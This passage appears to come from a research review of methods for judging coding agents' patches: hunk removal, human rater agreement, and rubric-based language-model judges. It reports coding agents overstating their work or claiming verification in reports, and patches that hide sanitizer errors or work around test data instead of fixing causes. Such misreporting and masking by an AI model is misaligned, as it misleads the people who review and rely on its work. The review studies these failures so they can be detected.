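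The opposite problem arises when one hunk mixes a necessary line with unnecessary ones. Removing the hunk then makes all of its lines look necessary, unless someone splits it into smaller pieces.

A flaky test, which sometimes passes or fails by chance, is more dangerous. If each of the six failing selections from Patch 2 had a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance of at least one false pass would be about 26%. A false pass in run 1 would make ddmin permanently discard D and return A and B, wrongly suggesting that hunk A mattered. Rerunning the test several times on the final selection would expose this error. A false failure does less harm because it usually leaves only an extra hunk in the result.

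### Unneeded code in agents' patches

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* applies leave-one-out removal to the patches from 7,660 successful runs by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Of these runs, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 were on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five languages. The researchers split each patch into blocks, merging neighbouring hunks with at most one unchanged line between them. They then reverted each block separately and reran the task's tests. They graded the developers' patches the same way.

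On Verified, an average of 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed to pass the tests, compared with 86.4% for developers' patches. On DeepSWE, the figures were 79.7% and 78.5%. The three Gemini Flash models scored lowest on Verified, at 76.5% to 79.1%.

Patches with only one code block raise these scores. They always score 100% because removing the block restores the buggy program, which shows only that the patch has some effect. Half of the developers' patches and 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's had only one block. On patches with more than one, the averages fell to about 75% for agents and 72.9% for developers.

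The researchers also traced each block to the step that last changed it. Of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks on Verified, only 154 (about 4%) came from steps in which the agent was exploring, reproducing the bug or testing a hypothesis, while 83% came from steps in which it was writing its proposed solution. Hunk A would belong to this larger group because the agent wrote it as the fix and left it in after it had no effect.

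*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) instead describes unneeded code as left over from the agent's search, such as speculative edits and abandoned hypotheses. The two accounts can overlap, since the agent may have written the code as its intended fix and later abandoned the hypothesis behind it.

TRIM uses the agent's trajectory to choose what to remove. It first tries removing everything the agent changed between two test runs, then all the changes to one file, and finally single edits. It keeps a removal if the tests still pass and the patch gets shorter. On Linux kernel bugs, it shortened the patches from four agent frameworks by 17.9% to 32.9% on average.

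In one of these patches, SWE-agent changed 21 lines in five hunks to fix a memory leak. Only three of those lines were necessary, and they matched the developers' fix. So removing parts of a patch can reveal a sound repair among unnecessary changes, as well as an edit that doesn't contribute to the fix, like hunk A.

Mathai and colleagues also ran delta debugging on the hunks of one framework's patches. It removed 31.5% of the code, about as much as TRIM's 32.9%, but needed about 5,200 test runs instead of 2,600. Each kernel test took about 30 minutes, so TRIM saved considerable time. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) argue that delta debugging needs too many test runs for large-scale repair. Whether it does depends on the benchmark. Agents' patches had only about two code blocks on average on Verified, but about 28 blocks of all kinds on DeepSWE. With 28 blocks,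 ddmin needs 868 runs in the worst case.

Luo and colleagues avoid the repeated runs by training a small model, RECAP, to rewrite patches more concisely. Across four repair systems, patches changed an average of 242% more lines than the developers' patches before rewriting and 4% more afterward, and the number of resolved tasks didn't fall. But a rewritten patch can contain new code, so it doesn't show which of the original hunks fixed the failure.

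Patch size is also a poor guide to what is necessary. Luo and colleagues found that the median of 28 systems changed 122% more lines in its successful patches than the developers did in theirs. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* similarly reports 2.33 times as many changed lines, but most of the extra edits on Verified were tests and documentation. Counting only code, the median model changed 0.86 times as many lines as the developers.

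Asking a model which hunks are necessary works less well than removing them. When the researchers had models justify every hunk of their own patches and drop any they couldn't justify, the models found only 35.5% of the unneeded code. Where the original model was unavailable, a closely related one did the audit. A model's explanation of a hunk is therefore weak evidence that the hunk is needed.

None of these studies compares the necessary hunks with the agent's stated diagnosis, and no published work seems to have done so. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* has already done much of the experimental work, with a verdict on every code block and a trajectory for every patch. Someone would still have to extract the diagnoses and decide which blocks match them.

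### Results depend on the test

If a test is repeatable, removing a hunk and rerunning the test shows whether the hunk affects the result, without anyone having to judge. But an "unneeded" hunk is only unneeded for passing that test. In the developers' own patches, 33% of the code blocks were not needed to pass the benchmark's tests, and developers are unlikely to write that much useless code.

To look for behaviour that the tests missed, the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol write small scripts that call the changed code and print the results. They ran the scripts on the agent's patch, on the same patch without the block, and on the developers' fix. Of 3,559 agent blocks that the tests didn't need:

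- 35.5% made the program behave like the developers' fix, so they were probably useful but untested
- 44.6% changed behaviour that the developers' fix left alone
- 11.5% made no difference that the scripts could detect

The rest gave mixed results or matched neither version. Even these scripts could count hunk A as a change in behaviour if they called make_key directly, as the flawed test for the cache bug did.

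Whether agents or developers appear to include fewer unneeded blocks also depends on the standard. When the researchers counted a block as needed if the tests required it or if it behaved like the developers' fix, agents scored 92.5% and developers 97.0%, which reversed the original ranking. This standard favours developers, because any behaviour their blocks add will match their own fix. When every block that changed behaviour counted as needed, agents were slightly ahead again, at 97.8%.

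Removing the parts of a good patch that aren't needed to pass the available tests can damage it. The researchers pruned 2,495 patches using the agents' own tests and the projects' existing ones, and 10.9% of the patches then failed the benchmark's tests. In Mathai and colleagues' experiment on Verified, pruning broke only three of 330 patches. They required each pruned patch to keep passing the tests that the agent had run during the repair, which may have been a stricter check.

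A hunk can seem unnecessary because the test doesn't cover the part of the diagnosis that the hunk addresses. In django-13512, Chinese text appeared as escape codes both in a form and on a read-only page, so a complete fix might have one hunk for each. If the test checked only the form, it would still pass without the read-only hunk, even though fixing the diagnosed problem requires both.

A weak test can also lead us to credit the wrong repair. Zeller and Hildebrandt saw a similar effect when they shrank a 1,000-character input that crashed the text formatter NROFF. When they counted any crash, they got down to two characters, but those caused a different crash from the original, which took 60 characters to reproduce.

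The reported test for the cache bug opens only the home page, so removing parts of the patch correctly shows that the test passes only with B and D, even though they fix only a symptom. If the researcher adds the contact-page test written from the diagnosis, the full Patch 2 fails, so ddmin has no passing patch to start from.

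## Human labels of cause and symptom fixes

Someone usually has to read the code to decide whether a patch fixes the cause of a failure or only a symptom. Researchers check automatic measures against these human judgments, so they can't show that a measure is more accurate than the people who made them. How often those people agree with each other roughly indicates how far to trust their judgments.

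### Kappa and prevalence

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of patches to which two raters give the same label. It is too generous, because two people who labelled patches at random would also agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. If both raters call a share q of the patches cause fixes, pₑ = q² + (1 − q)². (Fleiss's kappa does the same for three or more raters, and Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that allows for missing ratings.)

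The same raw agreement can produce very different kappas, depending on how common each label is. Suppose two raters label 100 patches:

| | Labels split evenly | 90% cause fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Both say cause fix | 45 | 85 |
| Both say symptom fix | 45 | 5 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The lower kappa reflects a real weakness, not just a quirk of the formula. In the second column, each rater found ten symptom fixes and the other rater confirmed only five of them, compared with 45 out of 50 in the first column. When symptom fixes are rare, raters can agree on nearly every patch and still be unreliable at identifying the symptom fixes, which matter most.

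### Kumushi and Codex

In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Hulin Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) had people label patches from two agents, Codex and Kumushi, as root-cause fixes or symptom fixes. Codex is OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent. Kumushi, which the researchers built, first ranks the functions most likely to be connected with a crash and gives the agent that list. Both used GPT-5.2 to repair 178 security bugs in C and C++ programs.

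The raters saw only patches that stopped the crash, passed the developers' tests and withstood 12 hours of testing with automatically generated variants of the crashing input. Codex passed all these automatic checks on 153 bugs and Kumushi on 152, so the checks couldn't separate the two agents.

The eight raters were graduate students with experience in vulnerability research. Three worked on each bug. They reproduced the crash and identified its cause before labelling any patch, and they didn't know which agent had written which patch. They could consult the developers' fix but didn't treat it as the right answer, since developers often fix only symptoms too. Each rater worked alone, wrote a justification for the label, and noted whether the patch contained unrelated changes. A majority vote decided the final label.

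| | Codex | Kumushi |
|---|---|---|
| Patches labelled | 153 | 152 |
| Root-cause fixes | 119 (77.8%) | 129 (84.9%) |
| Patches with unrelated changes | 33 (21.6%) | 43 (28.3%) |
| Raw agreement on cause or symptom | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Kappa on cause or symptom | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Kappa on unrelated changes | 0.64 | 0.47 |

About a fifth of the patches that passed all the automatic checks were symptom fixes. The difference between the agents' rates was not statistically significant.

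Kappas were modest when raters labeled patches as root-cause or symptom fixes. Hulin Wang and colleagues attribute this to prevalence, because raters chose "root-cause fix" 75% of the time for Codex and 83% for Kumushi. But the kappas and these percentages together also imply that when one rater called a patch a symptom fix, a second rater agreed only about 60% of the time.

The kappas may even be slightly too high. With only two labels in these proportions, the raw agreement would give kappas of about 0.5. The researchers counted abstentions as a third label and calculated agreement over all 161 bugs that at least one agent had patched. For eight or nine of those bugs, the agent being assessed had no patch to label, so the raters presumably all abstained, which would count as perfect agreement.

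The raters also compared the two patches for each of the 144 bugs that both agents patched. They preferred Kumushi's patch for 68 bugs and Codex's for 39, and called the other 37 a tie. This difference was significant (p = 0.0065), but it reflects more than which agent fixed more root causes. If both patches fixed the cause, raters chose the more precise one and then considered unrelated changes. The counts of root-cause fixes can explain at most 19 bugs of Kumushi's 29-bug lead, so at least ten must come from the other criteria.

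One of the symptom fixes looks like a real mismatch between diagnosis and patch. In the audio library libsndfile, a malformed file could declare a block size that didn't fit the layout the decoder expected, and the decoder then wrote past the end of its buffer. Codex stated that the code was missing a check that the block's data divides evenly among the audio channels, but it dropped the idea after reading more of the surrounding code. Its patch checked only for a minimum size and added guards in the loop where the crash occurred. Kumushi's patch rejected the malformed file when the program first read it.

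The labels don't capture this mismatch, because they compare the patch with the true cause. Codex would have received the same label if it had blamed the loop from the start, although its patch would then have matched its diagnosis.

### Raters with their own criteria

The Kumushi raters shared definitions of a cause fix and a symptom fix. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Sherry Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when each rater decides what a good fix requires. Three of the researchers judged 52 patches for five bugs at Google that had been reported by sanitizers, which are tools that detect errors such as invalid memory access while a program runs. All 52 patches made the failing test pass.

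Each rater read each bug's report and reference patch, wrote a rubric (a list of requirements for a valid fix), and marked every patch as valid or invalid. The raters then marked the patches again using a colleague's rubrics.

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Three raters, each with their own rubrics | 0.31 |
| The same rater with two different sets of rubrics | 0.35–0.49 |
| Two raters sharing one rater's rubrics | 0.53–0.84 |
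| Three new raters with refined rubrics | 0.66 |

When raters used a different rubric, they disagreed with their own earlier labels nearly as much as they had disagreed with each other. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from the criteria. The reasons for disagreement included different interpretations of the root cause, different views on unnecessary changes and non-functional requirements, and misunderstandings of the code.

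For the refined rubrics, the three raters discussed their disagreements and agreed on a template that gives the root cause, a checklist of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. The new raters had taken no part in this work, so their kappa of 0.66 suggests that a written rubric can convey most of what a rater needs. With only five bugs, though, one unusually clear or confusing rubric could change these kappas a lot.

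A shared rubric can also lead raters to agree on a wrong answer if it misidentifies the cause. It may also be too narrow. In the invented cache bug, raters whose rubric requires make_key to include the language would reject a patch that gives each language its own cache, even though the patch keeps pages in different languages separate. They would accept it if the rubric required only that separation.

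A patch can also fix the cause without counting as "valid". The researchers' sample rubric is for a bug in which the program reads an uninitialized variable. It requires the fix to use a particular style of C++ initialization, so a patch that removes the cause in another style would be invalid.

Sherry Shi and colleagues later labelled 115 patches for 48 bugs as a benchmark for an automatic judge. Even with refined rubrics, all three raters agreed on only 81 patches (70.4%), and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60. This is about 80% agreement between any two raters, almost the same as the 0.81 for Codex's patches. In 15 of the 34 disputed cases, a rater had overlooked a requirement in the rubric. Nine other disputes were about unnecessary changes, eight arose from an ambiguous rubric, and only two were about whether the code was correct.

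After discussion, the raters judged 71 of the 115 patches invalid (62%). The share of symptom fixes in the Kumushi study was 19%, but the two rates can't be compared because the bugs, agents and standards all differ.

### Existing datasets

Several teams have published labels that might help validate a measure of consistency. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), *CodeTracer* (Han Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) and *TrajAudit* (Minxing Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) label the steps at which agents' runs go wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) labels what agents write about finished work, as does a study of pull requests by Gong and colleagues, which also includes hand-labelled examples.

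| Study | Labelled sample | Agreement | What the labels compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | 148 runs, about 30 of them coding runs | No kappa; review changed 5.6% of steps in coding runs | Each step with what the agent should have done |
| Han Li and colleagues | About 3,300 runs | Kappa 0.73 for the decisive step | Each step with a correct solution |
| Minxing Wang and colleagues | 102 failed runs | Kappa 0.78 for the decisive step | Each step with what would have solved the task |
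| Yang and colleagues | 339 claims from agents' reports | Mean kappa 0.76 for the type of claim | The report with the record of the work |
| Gong and colleagues | 974 pull requests | Kappa 0.89 on 600 of them | The description with the changed code |

The first three label an agent's behaviour against the truth, and the last two label the agent's account of its work against the record or the code. None systematically labels whether a patch addresses the cause the agent diagnosed.

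*TrajAudit* comes fairly close to labeling mismatches between diagnosis and patch. Its guideline distinguishes faulty reasoning from sound reasoning followed by a faulty action, such as a bad edit, and some runs with sound reasoning and a faulty action would be mismatches. Annotators are also told to ignore wrong hypotheses until the agent has settled on one, which is a sensible way to choose the diagnosis to compare with a patch. But the published counts divide the errors by phase of work, with 42 in locating the fault and 43 in writing the patch, so they don't show how many followed sound reasoning.

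The annotators checked their labels by correcting the marked step in 30 randomly chosen runs and letting the agent continue. All 30 runs then succeeded, but the researchers reported no control runs without the correction. They had also kept only runs with exactly one failing test, which were probably closer to success than most.

In *CodeTracer*, annotators had the reference solution and traced each failure backward from the failing test to the earliest decision that led to it. Their error types include incorrect hypotheses and edits in the wrong place. An edit in the wrong place gets the same label whether it follows from a wrong diagnosis or departs from a correct one. The labels for the claims that Wang and colleagues traced to defects have a similar limit, because they compare the agent's reasoning with the truth rather than with its edits.

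*TRAIL* contains a labelled mismatch between an agent's words and its action. The agent wrote that it would now call a search agent, but its code only printed the request. The label is "tool selection error", so filtering by category would not isolate such cases. The 5.6% revision rate (25 of the 444 steps that reviewers checked) is also less reassuring than it looks, because only about a fifth of the steps in coding runs contain an error.

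### Labels of agents' reports and pull requests

Yang and colleagues studied conversations between developers and coding agents. Of 435 sampled work reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported. To classify such claims, they collected cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted the problem. In 69.3% of the 339 claims collected this way, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, and in another 25 (7.4%) it presented an unproven cause as established.

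One of their cases closely resembles hunk A. A user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them and reported that the tables would now exist. But the routine split its instructions into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. All of them did, so the edit had no effect, even though it was in a sensible place. A dataset of mismatches needs cases like this, although the label here applies to the claim that the fix worked rather than to the diagnosis.

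One researcher assigned the labels behind the 37.2% figure, and another verified them. A reviewer may accept an existing label that they would not have chosen themselves, so the figure is less reliable than one from independent raters. The kappa of 0.76 applies only to the classification of the 339 claims.

Of the 5,319 bug-fix pull requests that Gong and colleagues scored automatically, 2.1% were highly inconsistent with their descriptions. Across all task types, the rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers sorted the hand-labelled inconsistencies into eight types. The common ones were claims of changes that weren't in the code, descriptions that left out significant changes (22.0%) and placeholder text (18.8%). A description can have either of the last two faults even if the patch fully carries out the agent's diagnosis.

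Two smaller sets of labels concern claims that work is complete or verified. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build or modify other agents. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered a modified agent, that agent made at least one claim about its own work that the records contradicted. When judging the building agents' reports, the researchers didn't count a claim as unsupported merely because the product later failed a hidden test. Consistency labels also need to separate what the agent said from whether the work succeeded.

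*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) found unsupported claims of verification in 13 of 510 runs (2.5%) before any run was resumed. A single AI assistant reviewed the records and could see the study's aggregate results, which might have influenced its decisions. The gap between 2.5% and 37.2% probably comes more from definitions than from the agents, since this study looked for a single kind of claim and the other counted any unsupported claim in a whole report.

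### What a suitable dataset would need

A dataset for measuring consistency should label separately whether the diagnosis is true, whether the patch acts on it, and whether the patch works. Researchers can't tell from a single label such as "symptom fix" or "invalid" whether the agent misunderstood the bug or understood it and patched something else.

Different people should answer the first two questions. One group would extract the last diagnosis before the final edit and check it against the code. A second group would receive the diagnosis and the patch, and decide whether the patch changes the mechanism described in the diagnosis. They would need the repository, because they have to know when the site works out the visitor's language to tell that hunk A is idle. To avoid hindsight bias, they should not see the test results or the reference patch. Tests and expert review could then answer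 the third question.

The second group would also need a rubric for each diagnosis, written before anyone sees the patch. It should define what counts as changing the mechanism and include the answer "too vague to judge", so that vague diagnoses don't show up as disagreement between raters.

Natural mismatches may be rare, so researchers could also plant some. They could replace a working edit with an idle one like hunk A, or pair a patch with a plausible diagnosis from a different run on the same bug. Someone would have to check these pairs, because two runs may give the same cause in different words. Planted mismatches may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, tested a tool for diagnosing failed runs on one dataset with injected errors and two with natural ones. A study of consistency should likewise report its results for the two kinds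 separately.

The natural part would have to be fairly large. If 10% of patches were mismatched, 500 patches would contain about 50 mismatches. A detector that caught 45 of them would have a measured sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 96%. Hulin Wang and colleagues give a figure of 16 minutes per patch for expert review. At that rate, three raters would need 400 hours in total to label all 500.

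Some existing tools would benefit from such labels. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026), for example, describes a tool that reconstructs the agent's repair reasoning and the problem its patch addresses, then checks both against the bug report. Labels that record only whether the stated cause is true or whether the patch passes tests can't show how often such a tool judges mismatches correctly.

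### Why base rates matter

A detector can be accurate on both kinds of patch and still raise mostly false alarms. Its sensitivity is the share of mismatched patches it flags, and its specificity is the share of consistent patches it leaves alone. If both are 90%, the results for 1,000 patches depend on how many are mismatched:

| Mismatched patches | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
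|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 100 (10%) | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 (50%) | 450 | 50 | 90% |

When 10% of patches are mismatched, only half of the detector's alarms are correct, because its small error rate applies to nine times as many consistent patches as mismatched ones. A test set in which half the patches are planted mismatches would not reveal this problem, since 90% of the alarms would be correct. The detector could still be useful for screening, because a reviewer who read only the 180 patches flagged out of 1,000 would find 90 of the 100 mismatches.

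The score that Gong and colleagues used for pull requests shows the same effect in real data. Its published precision and recall imply that about 42 of the 600 labelled pull requests were clearly misaligned, and that the score flagged 23 of those and about eight of the other 558. Its specificity was therefore nearly 99%, but those eight made up a quarter of its alarms.

The share of patches that a detector flags is also a poor estimate of how many are mismatched. In the 10% case, it flags 18%. If f is the detector's false-alarm rate (one minus its specificity), the estimate can be corrected:

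mismatch rate = (share flagged − f) / (sensitivity − f)

This gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 10%. But the correction depends on an accurate f, which has to come from human labels. Suppose the true false-alarm rate is 12% but imperfect labels put it at 10%. The corrected estimate is then about 12% when the true rate is 10%, and about 4.5% when the true rate is 2%.

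## Language-model judges that use a rubric

Experts take about 16 minutes to label each patch, which is too slow for a large study with thousands of patches. A language model can apply a written rubric to all of them. Sherry Shi and colleagues built such a judge for sanitizer bugs at Google, and it decides whether a patch is a valid fix. Their human raters agreed much better once they shared rubrics. With a different rubric, a similar judge could decide whether a patch acts on the agent's diagnosis.

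### From draft rubric to verdict

The procedure has three steps:

1. The model Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the bug report and the reference patch and drafts a rubric for the bug, following the template that the human raters had agreed on.
2. A developer corrects the draft and writes down a reason for each edit. Another developer checks the edits.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the bug report, a patch and the finished rubric. It writes out its thinking, labels the patch valid or invalid, and gives a short justification.

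People do their part only once per bug, and the judge can then label any number of patches for it.

The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts (88%), though the median change was only 14% of a draft's length. Most edits were deletions. In 31 drafts they removed unnecessary requirements, such as a rule that changes must be minimal. In ten they loosened requirements that only a near copy of the reference patch could meet. In nine they corrected factual errors, including wrong descriptions of the root cause. The model made these errors even though it was given the developers' fix. They are the most worrying problem, because a judge with the wrong cause in its rubric may reject patches that fix the real one.

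### A rubric for the cache bug

A finished rubric for the invented cache bug might look like this:

```
Root cause
  make_key builds the cache key from the page's address alone, so visitors
  who use different languages share one stored copy of each page.
```

The site must give visitors who use different languages separate copies of every page. It must know a visitor's language before it looks for a stored copy, and it must still cache its pages.

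Acceptable fixes
  Add the language to the key, after moving the language check ahead of it.
  Give each language its own cache.

Unacceptable fixes
  Keep a single page out of the cache.
  Shorten the time that pages stay in the cache.
```

Patch 1, which makes the home page skip the cache, fails all three requirements. English and French visitors still share a stored copy of the contact page, the site still looks for that copy before it determines the language, and it no longer caches the home page. The patch also matches the first unacceptable fix. The judge should label it invalid and explain that it avoids the collision on one page but leaves the shared key in place.

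Patch 2 is a harder test. Hunk A looks like the first acceptable fix but has no effect, and Sherry Shi and colleagues' judge can't detect this because it doesn't see the rest of the repository. Requirement 2 is relevant, but the judge lacks the information to apply it. The developers who refine the rubric would have to add that the site calls make_key before it works out the language. A judge that reads only the report, the patch and the rubric has no information about unchanged code beyond what the rubric provides.

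### Agreement with people

Sherry Shi and colleagues compared the judge's labels with those of their human raters on 115 patches for 48 bugs. All the patches passed the test that reproduced the bug. On the 81 patches where the raters had been unanimous from the start, kappa between the judge and the raters was 0.75, with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.94. (Precision is the share of the patches the judge accepted that the raters also accepted, and recall is the share of valid patches that the judge accepted.) The table shows the results on all 115 patches, along with what happened when the judge received something other than the refined rubric:

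| The judge received | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refined rubric | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| The draft, before any human edits | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| A draft written without the template | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| The reference patch and no rubric | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.84 |

For finding symptom fixes, the most important figure is the share of invalid patches that the judge accepted, which the published results imply was 31% (22 of the 71 that the raters had settled on as invalid). Most of these mistakes were on difficult patches. The judge accepted 14 of the 25 that the raters had first disagreed about, compared with eight of the 46 that they had unanimously called invalid. In this sample, the judge's rejections were strong evidence that a patch was bad, since 49 of 52 matched the raters' verdict, but its acceptances were only moderate evidence that a patch was good.

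Human editing of the rubric seems to matter a great deal. With the unedited draft, the judge rejected about a third of the valid patches, often because the draft described the reference patch too closely. Overall, the judge did no better with an unedited draft than with the reference patch alone.

But this comparison favours the refined rubric. The human raters used the same refined rubrics to label the patches, so the judge had their exact criteria only in that condition. If a rubric led both the judge and the raters to the same mistake, the study would have counted it as agreement. The sample was also fairly uniform. Sanitizers report these bugs in a fixed format, 44 of the 48 bugs were in C++, and one repair system wrote all the patches.

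### Why the judge rejected patches that passed

The researchers then ran the judge on a larger set, in which 504 patches had passed the reproduction tests. It rejected 219 of them (43.5%). A model grouped the judge's justifications by theme:

| Reason for rejection | Share of the 219 |
|---|---|
| Breaks a specific requirement in the rubric | 60.6% |
| Doesn't address the root cause | 26.6% |
| Fixes only part of the problem | 7.3% |
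| Introduces a new problem | 5.5% |

About 58 patches, or 12% of those that passed, were therefore rejected for missing the root cause. Some suppressed the sanitizer's error message without fixing the undefined behaviour that caused it. Others changed production code to work around bad test data.

The 12% is a rough estimate of how common symptom fixes were. Some rejections were plainly wrong. In five, the judge mentioned compilation errors in patches that had already compiled and passed the tests, because the rubric demanded a dependency that those patches didn't need. The judge also accepted almost a third of the invalid patches in the labelled sample, so the 285 patches it accepted probably include more symptom fixes.

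The largest group includes patches that may well remove the cause but manage memory by hand where the rubric requires a safer construct. A study of causes would have to drop such requirements from the rubric or have the judge report on each requirement separately.

### Rubrics without a reference patch

Outside a benchmark there is usually no reference patch to draft from. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore the unrepaired repository and write a rubric from what it found. Each item has a weight w from 1 to 3. GPT-5 reads a patch and gives each item a score s of 0 or 1, and the patch's overall score is

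S = Σ w·s / Σ w

They tested this on SWE-bench Verified, with 16 patches per task from the model Qwen3-32B. If one patch passed the hidden tests and another failed, the passing patch had the higher score about 89% of the time. Submitting the highest-scoring patch for each task resolved 40.6% of tasks, compared with 22.6% for a random choice. A judge that saw only the issue and the patch reached 37.1%, so the rubric itself added only 3.5 percentage points.

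Some patches passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. In a sample of 100 tasks, GPT-5 reviewed the rubric items that such patches had failed, with access to the hidden tests and the reference patch. It considered 54% of the failed items useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. It judged the other 46% redundant, too specific or at odds with the task. GPT-5 had also done the original grading, so this isn't an independent check.

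The agent that writes such a rubric has to diagnose the bug itself. If it gets the cause wrong, the judge will grade every patch against that misdiagnosis, and no developer has reviewed the rubric to catch the error.

### Reviewers that can run the code

A judge with access to the repository could in principle discover that hunk A does nothing. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models this kind of access. The models reviewed 90 patches that agents had written for Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They could read the code and write and run tests, but had no rubric. All the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. By the researchers' corrected labels, which came mostly from the stronger SWE-ABS tests, 55 were wrong. The table shows the share of those 55 that each model accepted at three settings for how much work it does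 before answering:

| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

More effort helped, but even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Opus rejected two of the 35 correct patches at every setting, and Haiku at medium effort rejected the most, at seven.

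Many of the accepted patches may not be wrong. A model used to check the labels classified the tested behaviour as clearly required by the issue for only six of the 55 patches, and as not required for 32. The reviewers accepted more patches in the second group, as expected if the tests were too strict.

Memory also complicates judging, because a model that remembers the developers' fix may be comparing the patch with it even if it wasn't given the fix. When given only the text of an issue, Opus could reproduce every line of the fix that wasn't already in that text for 38 of 67 issues. It accepted 71% of wrong patches in reviews where its memory of the fix seemed decisive, compared with 46% in the rest, though the difficulty of the patches could explain this difference.

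A judge that deliberately compares patches with the developers' fix also rejects sound repairs made elsewhere in the code. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) uses such a judge on patches for Linux kernel crashes and accepts only those with the same structure and logic as the developers' patch. Agents stopped 74% of the crashes on the first attempt, but only about 20% of their patches closely matched the developers'. Some of the others may be sound repairs, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how many patches left the cause in place.

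### How a fixed judge's errors change with the agent

Researchers could tolerate a judge's errors if its error rates were the same for every agent. Jiapeng Li (2026) tested whether they are in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*. The study used patches for the same 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 35 public configurations of mini-swe-agent, most with different underlying models. Three judges saw the issue and the patch, but no rubric, and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. Li compared their verdicts with the benchmark's test results.

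| Judge | Failing patches accepted, median agent | Range across agents | Passing patches rejected, median agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

The judges accepted more of the failing patches from the more capable agents. Li compared failing patches for the same task to check that this wasn't just due to which tasks each agent failed. The judges accepted those from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. They also accepted more of the capable agents' correct patches, but this increase was smaller, so the judges were worse at telling correct patches from failing ones when the agents were more capable. Eight configurations of OpenHands later showed the same pattern on the same tasks.

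The tests might be the cause if they wrongly fail more patches from capable agents. Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample of patches without the test results. It judged 23% of the failing patches that most judges had accepted to be correct, and this rate was no higher for capable agents than for weak ones. Humans have not yet checked GPT-5.5's labels.

A short calculation shows what this does to a comparison between two versions of an agent. Let p be the share of patches that are really correct, s the share of correct patches that the judge accepts and a the share of incorrect ones that it accepts. The judge then reports a success rate of

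q = s·p + a·(1 − p)

If s and a are the same for both versions, the judge multiplies the real difference between them by s − a, which shrinks it but keeps its direction. If a differs between versions, the judge can report an improvement that didn't happen. For example, if both versions solve 60% of tasks and s is 90% for both, but a is 40% for the old version and 50% for the new one, the judge reports 70% for the old version and 74% for the new one.

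Li examined 20 pairs of successive versions with each of the three judges. On average, the judges overstated the newer version's gain by 2.8 points. In eight of the 60 comparisons, a judge found a statistically significant improvement that the tests could not confirm, and in three, a judge missed one that the tests showed. In one pair, the newer version scored 0.4 points lower on the tests, but two of the judges reported gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. The judges still ranked the 35 agents in roughly the right order, and they never confidently reported a decline as an improvement or the reverse.

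The correction already described for imperfect detectors makes the error worse if s and a are measured on labelled patches from the old version. In the example, the corrected rate for the new version is (0.74 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40), or 68%, so the false gain doubles from four points to eight. In Li's data, the correction raised the average error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Only labels for the new version's own patches can correct its rate reliably.

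The same thing could happen to a measure of consistency. If more capable agents write more convincing mismatches, a fixed judge will miss more of them, and the reported mismatch rate will fall from one agent version to the next even if the real rate stays the same.

Li's judges had no rubric. A rubric might reduce the problem by telling the judge what to look for, but it can also create a new problem. In a separate test on customer-service conversations, judges had to check whether agents had followed company policy, which included a minor rule against using a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet often broke this rule, while one built on GPT-4o seldom did. On retail tasks, the Claude agent's success rate was nine points higher by the benchmark's own measure, yet GPT-6 Sol, acting as judge, put the GPT-4o agent 17.8 points ahead. It cited the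 rule in nearly a third of the successful Claude conversations it rejected. A coding rubric with strict style requirements could distort a comparison between agents in the same way.

### Persuasive explanations and related models

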